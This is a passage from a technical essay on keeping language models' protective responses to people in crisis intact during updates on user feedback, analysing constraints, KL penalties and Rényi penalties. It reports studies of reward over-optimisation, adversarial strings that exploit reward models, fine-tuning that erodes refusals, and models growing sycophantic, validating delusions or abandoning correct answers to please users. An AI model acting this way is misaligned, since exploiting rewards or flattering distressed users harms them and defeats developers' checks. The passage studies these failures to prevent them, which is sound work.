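where $\lambda$ is the price of failure, known as a Lagrange multiplier. If the model breaks the limit, the inner minimisation raises $\lambda$ indefinitely, so no amount of reward can compensate. If the model stays below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to zero. When at least one possible policy stays strictly below the limit, there is a single price $\lambda^*$ at which the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. This result treats the policy as free to take any probabilities, which a real network can only approximate.

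The right penalty depends on the reward. Suppose a crisis prompt has two possible replies, and the reference model gives the unprotective one 1% of the time. The limit on that rate is also 1%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table compares a fixed penalty of 0.25 with enforcing the limit as the reward for the unprotective reply changes.

| Reward advantage of the unprotective reply | Its chance at a fixed price of 0.25 | Its chance under a 1% limit | Price that the limit implies |
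|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 1% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 11% | 1% | 0.50 |

The two methods give the same result only in the middle row. If a new round of user ratings doubles the appeal of the unprotective reply, a fixed penalty that used to be right allows eleven times as many failures. If the reward already favours the protective reply, the limit has no effect, but the fixed penalty continues to reduce failures.

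*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence to train with a constraint. The algorithm alternates between updating the model and updating $\lambda$, and the researchers describe the result as a penalty that adjusts as the model's harmfulness changes. The constraint therefore holds only to the extent that the adjustment is accurate, and it applies only to what the company measures.

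### Four readings of "preserved"

A limit must also apply to a specific quantity. A company could claim to have preserved crisis behaviour on average, in every conversation, in the worst cases, or with a stated statistical confidence. To compare these claims, suppose a cost model scores every unprotective crisis response 10 and every other response −1, and the cost limit is 0.

An average constraint limits the mean cost over all conversations. Here it gives no protection, because the mean cost is still −0.989 if the model fails in all 100 crises. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect safety compensation, because the negative costs of safe responses offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. In the paper's experiments, one model had an average cost below the limit even though nearly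 half of its responses were unsafe.

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, contains 332 about mental health. According to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), 4.5% of those (about 15) concern suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about 3) concern psychosis. A model could fail all of these with little effect on its overall score. Averaging scores over crisis conversations alone would solve much of this problem, but a company has to collect enough of them.

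A per-conversation constraint requires every response to have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues began with this goal but switched to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response. Peng and colleagues return to the per-conversation constraint with a penalty that counts only positive costs, so safe responses earn no credit. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to the constraint if $\lambda$ can grow without limit. In the two-reply example, a penalty that exceeds the reward advantage by 0.92 lowers the chance of failure to about one in a million, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. The reference model fails one time in a hundred, so it would break this constraint before any update.

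A tail constraint limits the worst part of the cost distribution, for instance the mean of the worst 1%. In a set of 100,000 conversations with 100 crises, the worst 1% is 1,000 conversations. Even if these include every crisis, the other 900 are harmless and dilute the mean. Shrinking the tail to 0.1% removes the dilution.

| What the limit of 0 applies to | Crisis failures needed to break it |
|---|---|
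| Mean cost of all 100,000 conversations | Not even 100 are enough |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% | 91 |
| Mean cost of the worst 0.1% | 10 |
| Mean cost of the 100 crisis conversations | 10 |
| Cost of every single response | 1 |

Methods that try to enforce the stricter limits during training need algorithms of their own.

Statistical confidence concerns how well the company knows any of these quantities. A complete claim gives a rate and a confidence level, such as "with 95% confidence, the model responds protectively in at least 98% of crisis conversations". Getting 99 protective responses in 100 test conversations doesn't justify that claim, because a model whose true rate is only 97% would fail at most once in about 19% of such tests. That model fails three times as often as a reference model with a 99% rate. A model that matches the reference exactly would still fail at least twice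 in 26% of tests. A company needs more test conversations to detect a smaller decline.

### A fixed floor or the last model

A company can require an updated model to meet a fixed floor, such as giving a protective response in at least 98% of crises, or to do no worse than the previous model. The relative standard is attractive because people don't have to agree on what level of performance is acceptable, but it allows any faults the previous model had to continue.

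Those faults can be large. On more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders scored the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as complying with the desired behaviour 27% of the time, against 92% for its October successor. A new model could therefore have failed nearly three-quarters of that test and been no worse than the August version. OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary use was surely much lower. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found similar gaps between generations. In its simulated conversations, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions and mania 69–82% of the time, while the newest models did so about 2–36% of the time, depending on the model.

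A fixed floor has the opposite weakness, because it lets a good model get worse. With a floor of 95%, an update to the reference model in the running example could raise failures from one to five per hundred crises and still pass. A company can require both, so that a candidate must meet the floor and stay within a small margin of the last model. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, for example, Sonnet 4.5 scored 78%, far better than the older Opus 4.1 at 56%, but it would have missed a floor of 80%.

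To compare the two models fairly, the company has to run both on the same conversations with the same grader. A score saved from the previous release may no longer be valid. OpenAI, for example, cautions that its measurement tools change over time and that future results may not be directly comparable with past ones.

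## The KL penalty toward a reference model

A KL penalty directly compares the updated model with the reference model, so it needs no grader or list of protective responses. However, it penalises helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

### Measuring drift

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

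The logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become, and the sum weights each response by its probability under the updated model. KL is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

For example, the reference model might respond protectively to a crisis prompt 99% of the time, and the updated model 89% of the time. The unprotective response, the only other outcome, has become eleven times as likely and contributes 0.11 × log 11, or 0.264, to the KL divergence. The protective response has become slightly less likely and contributes 0.89 × log(0.89/0.99), or −0.095. The total is 0.169 nats.

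The earlier example of the woman thinking about ending her life shows how little KL divergence reflects her safety. Swapping the probabilities of the curt and warm replies leaves her just as well protected but produces a divergence of 1.87 nats, while the update that makes failures twelve times as common produces only 0.19 nats.

### What the penalised objective produces

With the penalty, training tries to solve

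$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The penalty averages the per-prompt KL divergence over the training prompts. The reference is usually the model from just before the update, so the penalty doesn't include drift from earlier updates.

The solution takes only a few lines. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

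where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for that prompt turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the optimum is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

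Under this form, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, because any multiple of zero is zero. This rules out very little, since a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. The form also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses with equal rewards. If the curt and warm replies to the woman get the same user ratings, the curt reply stays ten times as likely as the warm one.

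Any response with nonzero probability under the reference model can become common if its reward is high enough. The table gives the reward advantage an unprotective response needs over a competing protective one to reach a 50% probability.

| Chance under the reference model | Advantage needed with β = 0.1 | Advantage needed with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 4.6 |
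| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 6.9 |

When β is 0.1, making the bad response a hundred times rarer in the reference model adds only 0.46 to the reward advantage it needs. Raising β gives more protection but also limits every improvement the update was meant to make.

The penalty works much better against text that the reference model would almost never write. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a public reward model scored highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Using it in 1% of replies would add over 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty would outweigh the gain at any sensible β. But a reply that agrees with a man who believes newsreaders are addressing him is fluent, ordinary text, and a reference model might well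 give it 3% of the time.

### The two directions of KL

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is called reverse KL and averages over responses from the updated model. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$, averages over responses from the reference model. Researchers usually use reverse KL in reinforcement learning, partly for convenience, since the algorithm already samples responses from the updated model.

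The two directions of the KL divergence differ sharply when an update nearly eliminates a behaviour or makes a very rare one common. Suppose the reference model asks a distressed user "is anyone with you?" in 10% of its replies, and one update cuts that to one in 100,000. Suppose another update raises a harmful habit from one in 100,000 replies to 10%.

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
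| A good habit falls from 10% to 0.001% | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| A bad habit rises from 0.001% to 10% | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Under reverse KL, losing the good habit entirely would add only 0.11 nats to the penalty, because the updated model would never produce the replies on which its probabilities differ most from the reference model's. Forward KL would grow without limit. The standard penalty, reverse KL, is therefore better at preventing new bad habits than at preserving occasional good ones. Crisis conversations need both kinds of protection, and the penalty for losing a good habit is smaller the less often the reference model showed it.

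The two directions of KL also cause confusion in research on forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that the theory is naturally stated in reverse KL, while experimenters often measure forward KL.

### The implicit penalty in DPO

DPO starts from the same closed form, but its loss depends only on the two responses in each training pair and never computes a KL divergence. People often describe it as having a built-in KL penalty because of that shared starting point. Its optimum would match the one above if the training pairs covered every possible response, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

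Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and the training pair contains only the first two.

| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Reply not in the data | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 |
| Update A | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Update B | 40% | 9.5% | 50.5% | 1.74 |

Both updates raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 4.1, so they have the same DPO loss at every β. But update B also moves half of the probability to a third reply that no one rated, and its KL is almost nine times that of the other update. The DPO loss would not penalise this shift even if the third reply affirmed a delusion. Reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty would handle this case better, because as the third reply became common, the algorithm would start to sample it, score it, and apply the KL penalty to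 it.

The explicit penalty is also limited, because the algorithm computes it only on prompts in the training set. Neither method directly restricts the model's behaviour on kinds of prompts that the update never includes, and rare kinds have little influence on the average.

### When the reward contains extreme errors

Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to curb over-optimisation of the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known evidence of that problem in 2023. According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao's team found that optimising a flawed reward improves true performance at first, but performance starts to fall once the KL divergence grows too large.

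Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't always guard against errors in the reward. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy can get an enormous reward while being no more useful than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

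In an invented example, the chance that a reply from the reference model has a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. An update that gives 1% of replies a reward above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. An update that gives one reply in 100,000 a reward above a million also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. As the reward errors become rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence needed for the same gain can fall toward zero. If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, even the first update would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

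If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough can raise the optimal policy's true value to any level. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet the gain in true value falls to zero as selection for higher rewards increases.

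They then tested two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores looked roughly normally distributed on most samples, and a search for high-scoring strings found none extreme enough to exploit at a small KL penalty. The theorem shows only that disastrous policies exist, and ordinary training may never find them. A bounded reward rules them out, and a reward that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up lies between 0 and 1, so catastrophic Goodhart probably isn't the main danger in updates on user feedback.

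The guarantee for light-tailed rewards also assumes that error and true value are independent, and the crisis conversation violates that assumption. Users who hold a delusion tend to reward the reply that confirms it, so the error is largest on some of the worst replies. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed.

### Rényi penalties

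One response to heavy tails is to charge more for large changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

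As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL. At higher orders, a response that has become far more likely dominates the sum even if it is still rare. In the heavy-tailed example, the two updates have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats. With α = 2, the divergences are about 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme exploit now gets the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average measured reward can rise, for a broad family of heavy tails that doesn't include the power law used here. Their bound doesn't show whether the responses are good.

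The optimal policy also changes shape. Under a Rényi budget it is normally proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $t$ is a threshold set by the budget, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. With α = 2, a response's probability grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, which is far gentler than the exponential. But a response below the threshold disappears. The KL optimum leaves every response at least some of its probability. If users rate a protective reply badly enough and the budget is loose enough, a Rényi penalty could remove it completely.

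Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the scores of a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to a power of up to 10 while keeping their signs. At the eighth power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens.

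They deliberately chose extreme conditions, and they acknowledge that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They didn't measure any safety behaviour. The results are a good reason to consider a Rényi penalty where a reward can produce very large outliers, but they offer little help with a reward that is moderately and consistently wrong about people in crisis.

### Whether drift predicts forgetting

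Training on a new task often damages a model's old abilities (catastrophic forgetting). If KL reliably tracked that damage, a company could monitor it during training and stop before safety behaviours suffered. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report a relationship close to this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less.

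They looked for a quantity that would explain the gap and chose forward KL, measured only on prompts from the new task. In a toy problem with images of digits and clothing, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL and 34–58% for measures of how far the model's weights had moved. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends forward KL as a practical way to estimate forgetting and cites the 96%, but that figure comes from the toy problem.

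Shenfeld and colleagues' proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning reinforces responses the model already gives, so it tends toward a policy that solves the new task while staying near the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward whatever answers the dataset contains. To check this, they worked out which correct labels for the toy problem were closest to the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

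The later *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning drifts less and forgets less. But across its models and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting is only 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In some of its comparisons, the model with the larger KL didn't forget more.

A KL penalty may not prevent forgetting even if KL divergence predicts it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty, so their main experiments don't show that adding one would have helped. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did test one. The study trained models that handle both images and text on five tasks in sequence, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. For the 4-billion-parameter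 model, average accuracy at the end of the sequence was 52.2% with a KL penalty and 48.5% without one. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty consistently slowed learning on new tasks and didn't consistently improve the final result.

Luo and colleagues trace this to the prompts. The penalty measures drift on the current task, while forgetting comes from drift on earlier ones. They prove that if the reward on an old task varies by at most $B$, training can't change average performance on that task by more than

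$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)}$$

where the KL is the average over prompts from the old task and covers the whole response. They state it per token, which comes to the same thing. Drift on new prompts can stand in for this quantity only if the new prompts resemble the old ones.

For a crisis conversation, let the reward be 1 for a protective response and 0 otherwise, so $B$ is 1. The drop from 99% to 89% has a forward KL of at least 0.081, and at that value the bound allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points, twice the actual loss. To guarantee a loss of no more than one point, the KL on crisis prompts would have to stay below 0.0002 nats per response. Almost any change of wording would exceed that, so the guarantee is too strict to use directly. The bound still shows that KL should be measured on crisis prompts, because a low KL on requests for recipes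 and code is very little evidence of how the model would respond to the man and his newsreaders.

Luo and colleagues' own method works without old prompts. It finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and discourages later changes to them. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised final accuracy to 67.3%, against 55.9% for the best competing reinforcement learning method. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped. All of these studies measured forgetting on tasks such as reasoning, coding and factual knowledge, so it is unknown whether a similar method would preserve a crisis response.

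### Penalties aimed at safety

Several 2026 methods concentrate the penalty where safety seems to be at stake. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, often with harmful examples mixed in on purpose, and measured whether the model still refused dangerous requests. They didn't cover updates on user feedback or responses to people in distress.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced PACT, which applies the penalty to individual tokens. They compared a safety-trained model with its pre-trained version on harmful prompts and listed the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Boosting these tokens in the pre-trained model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens did not help. PACT then fine-tunes with a forward KL restricted to the listed tokens, giving the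 most weight to those that changed most.

PACT also changes the reference model's input. When a training example is harmful, the reference model continues a harmful answer that has already begun, so it becomes less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the reference model makes without the user's prompt. Wang and colleagues added PACT's parts one at a time while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify news, with 10% harmful data. The last column gives the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test set that succeeded.

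| Version of the penalty | News accuracy | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| KL over all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the listed tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With weights on those tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the prompt-free reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With that reference fading later in the response | 89.1% | 13.5% |

The original model complied with 7% of these requests and the plainly fine-tuned one with 95%. An ordinary KL penalty helped only modestly. Restricting the penalty to a few tokens, the idea that gives the paper its title, accounted for only four percentage points of the improvement. The largest gain came from repairing the reference model, which matters when the training data contains harmful answers. With no harmful data, the plainly fine-tuned model complied with 8% of the requests and PACT with 6%, but PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

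Harmless data can do more damage than that. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to between 24% and 32%. The rate fell to between 0% and 3% when they added a squared penalty on changes to the raw score of a single word, "I", before the model converts scores to probabilities. This isn't a KL penalty, but it has the same aim. Alpaca is closer to ordinary chat than news classification is, so this result is probably more relevant to a company updating an assistant.

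Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the penalty from batch to batch. A harm score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on the KL term:

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max} - b_{\min})\, s_t$$

The KL penalty toward the reference model gets weight $b_t$, and the ordinary training loss gets $1 - b_t$. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty would get 10% of the weight for a harmless batch and 90% for the most harmful batch. The harmfulness score comes either from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers, or from a separate language model that judges the answer.

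After plain fine-tuning on 300 purely harmful examples, five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters complied with harmful requests about 97% of the time. With the adaptive penalty, they complied 1.7–9.1% of the time. Constrained SFT, an earlier method whose constraint doesn't depend on a harm score, reduced the rate to 4.3–14% and tied with the adaptive penalty on one model. Most of the protection therefore came from constraining the model at all, and adapting the constraint added a smaller improvement.

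Using either idea in crisis conversations would take more than changing the dataset. Words such as "I" and "cannot" mark a refusal, but a good reply to a suicidal person isn't a refusal. A penalty built around those words might preserve a curt reply that offers no help and leave a warm one unprotected. A company could make a new list by comparing good and bad crisis replies, although both kinds may open with the same sympathetic words. A harm score has a similar problem. The man asking whether to cut off his sister isn't requesting anything dangerous, so a classifier trained to spot harmful intent would probably give his message a low score and relax the penalty just when the agreeable reply was getting a thumbs-up.

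## Why averaged penalties under-protect rare crisis conversations

A KL penalty penalizes drift averaged over the training prompts, and roughly one conversation in a thousand is a crisis. This rarity shrinks the penalty for changing a crisis reply, but it shrinks the reward for changing it by the same factor, so rarity alone does not make the penalty a thousand times too weak. The penalty can still under-protect crisis conversations, depending on how developers set its strength and how far habits learned in ordinary conversations spread to crises.

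### What the mean KL shows

Suppose an update wrecks a model's crisis behaviour, so that protective replies fall from 99% to 10%. If a reply can only be protective or unprotective, the KL divergence on crisis prompts is

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}$$

That is a much larger shift than the drop from 99% to 89% in the earlier example, which came to 0.17 nats. But if crises make up 0.1% of conversations, the collapse adds only 0.004 nats to the average. The model could add the same amount by opening 54% of all its replies with a greeting instead of 50%.

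Developers often adjust β during training to hold the mean KL near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), which trained small Llama models to reason, gives a rule of this kind. It multiplies β by 1.5 if the KL rises more than 20% above a target of 0.03, and divides β by 1.5 if the KL falls more than 20% below it. β therefore stays the same while the KL is between 0.024 and 0.036. In a run exactly on target, the collapse would raise the KL from 0.030 to 0.034, which is too small a change for the rule to adjust β.

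This comparison favours the rule because it treats the target as KL per response. Training code commonly averages KL over tokens instead, in which case the collapse would raise the mean by about 0.00002 for 200-token replies.

Reporting the KL on crisis prompts separately would reveal the damage, but the penalty would still have to prevent it.

### One penalty strength for every prompt

The penalised objective averages over prompts, weighting each prompt's reward and KL penalty by how common the prompt is. If the policy can take any probabilities on each prompt independently, the average is highest when reward minus penalty is maximised on each prompt separately. A prompt's frequency changes how much it contributes to the average, but not which policy is best for it. The best policy for a crisis prompt is therefore the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, whether crises are one conversation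 in a thousand or one in two.

The outcome depends on the size of the reward advantage relative to β. The table assumes a reference model that gives an unprotective, validating reply 1% of the time. Its last column shows the smallest β that keeps that rate at or below 2%.

| Reward advantage of the validating reply | Its chance with β = 0.1 | β that holds it to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.14 |
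| 0.25 | 11% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.71 |
| 1 | over 99% | 1.42 |

A developer could avoid this by using a β of 0.71 everywhere, but the update would achieve very little. Suppose a better reply to an ordinary prompt has a 10% probability before training and a reward advantage of 0.3. Training raises that probability to 69% with β at 0.1, but to less than 15% with β at 0.71. Anyone who tunes β on ordinary conversations will therefore prefer the smaller value, which will then apply to crisis conversations too.

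Because crises are rare, they have almost no influence over which β the developer picks, although their rarity does not change the optimum for a given β. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) recommends choosing β by accuracy on a small held-out set when no reference answers exist, because its training reward always rose as β fell. The advice is sensible, but a held-out set of 1,000 typical conversations would contain about one crisis.

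The same paper reports that recent reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has cut β from 0.04 to 0.001, and in several cases to zero. The justification is that checking answers with a rule leaves no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. This doesn't apply when the reward is a prediction of whether users will press thumbs-up, because that prediction comes from a learned model. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 would raise the probability of the validating reply above 99%.

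Adjusting β automatically can also weaken this protection. If ordinary conversations drift less than the target allows, the rule in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* lowers β for every prompt. Lowering it one step, from 0.1 to 0.067, raises the probability of a validating reply with an advantage of 0.25 from 11% to 30%.

### Crises that training rarely samples

The exact optimum assumes that training has worked on every prompt for long enough, but real runs train on samples of prompts. If 0.1% of prompts are crises, the chance that a batch of 512 contains none is $0.999^{512}$, or about 60%. Over 1,000 batches, training would include roughly 512 crisis prompts. If the model generates eight replies to each and 1% of its crisis replies are unprotective, only about 40 of those prompts would produce at least one unprotective reply for the algorithm to score.

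In most batches, then, the penalty doesn't measure drift in crises at all, and protection depends on generalisation from ordinary prompts.

The penalty doesn't apply to prompts that never appear in training, but neither does the reward, because users can't rate responses the model never writes. If a model stored a separate answer for every prompt, its answers to unsampled crisis prompts would stay the same as the reference model's, and rarity would be their best protection. By this argument, a company should worry most about the crisis prompts it does sample.

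However, a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Rewarding it for agreeing with someone about a cover letter changes weights that also produce its answer to the man who thinks newsreaders are addressing him. Whether the reply holds therefore depends on how much agreeableness spreads to prompts that carried no reward, which is an empirical question.

### How far agreeableness spreads

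*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on emotional-support conversations with simulated users, with the users' final emotional state as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model couldn't see which ones. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50% and kept the KL penalty coefficient, β, at 0.01 throughout.

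They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The training conversations were in Chinese and the posts in English, so the test prompts were very different from anything the model had been rewarded for.

The untrained model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Every extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points, while training without any validation-seekers did not change it. Explicitly asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave posters almost no protection. The figure rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who did not.

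KL divergence from the starting model was a poor guide to how often a model endorsed at-fault posters. Among models with the same KL, those trained with a larger share of validation-seekers endorsed more of these posters. Differences in KL unrelated to that share predicted almost no change in endorsement.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained model could still tell who was at fault. It separated the two groups of posters at least as well as before, but it had a lower threshold for endorsing anyone. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model harmed only the 2% of users who rewarded harm. The difference seems to be whether the model can recognise those users. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model almost always endorsed validation-seekers and was stricter with everyone else.

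A general shift towards validation changes a model's behaviour less where the model already rarely fails. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% moved endorsement of at-fault posters by about 0.4 on a standard normal scale. The same shift would raise the failure rate of a crisis response from 1% to about 2.7%. This extrapolation is rough because nobody has shown that crisis replies move on the same scale as verdicts on family quarrels. Still, it suggests that spread alone would nearly triple failures but would not cut the success rate from 99% to 10%.

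Sycophancy also spread in experiments without simulated users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage of OLMo-3-7B. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. The preferred replies also didn't agree with users more often than the rejected ones.

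The researchers traced the change to the models that had written the replies. A large Qwen model, which gives in easily, wrote many of the preferred replies, and a very small one, which rarely gives in, wrote the rejected ones. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training on one kind of prompt had therefore changed behaviour on another kind, in either direction depending on the labels. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and the training signal came from differences between two models rather than from thumbs-up ratings.

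*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) comes closer to the case of a distressed user because it tests models on messages that express sadness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warmer models' error rate on factual and medical questions was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models, and the gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style mostly did as well as before or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss.

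But the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Crisis conversations call for both refusing harmful requests and correcting false beliefs. The warm models may well still refuse to tell a suicidal person which dose is lethal, but telling the frightened man that the newsreaders aren't speaking to him is the kind of correction they did worse.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) offers weaker support. It reports 40 reinforcement learning runs, each of which emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. Compared with a neutral baseline, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value ended more sycophantic, and all 20 that suppressed one ended less sycophantic. An unusual result in the shared baseline couldn't explain both patterns. However, the confidence interval overlapped the baseline's in 38 of the 40 runs, so most of the individual effects may be small.

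There is some evidence against this. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims and flattery correspond to different directions in a model's activations. By adding a vector to those activations, they could increase one of the three with little effect on the others. A model can therefore become more flattering without agreeing with more false claims. However, they targeted one behaviour at a time, whereas a reward based on user ratings increases whatever pleases users, and users may like flattery and agreement together.

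*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning generally adds more sycophancy than any other training stage. Some of a model's agreeableness in crisis conversations may therefore predate the preference update, though the update could still add to it.

On balance, the argument that crisis responses are safe because they earn no reward is too optimistic. Models also become more agreeable on prompts that earned no reward, and a KL penalty on the training prompts doesn't reliably prevent this. The effects are moderate in most of these experiments, and none of them measured responses to people in crisis. A severe collapse probably requires something more, such as training on crisis conversations that have their own thumbs-up ratings.

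### Oversampling crisis prompts

The simplest remedy is to raise the share of crisis conversations in the training prompts. If it goes from 0.1% to 5%, an average batch of 512 contains about 26 of them, and almost every batch has at least one. The collapse from 99% to 10% would then add 0.19 nats to the mean KL, enough to trigger an automatic adjustment of β.
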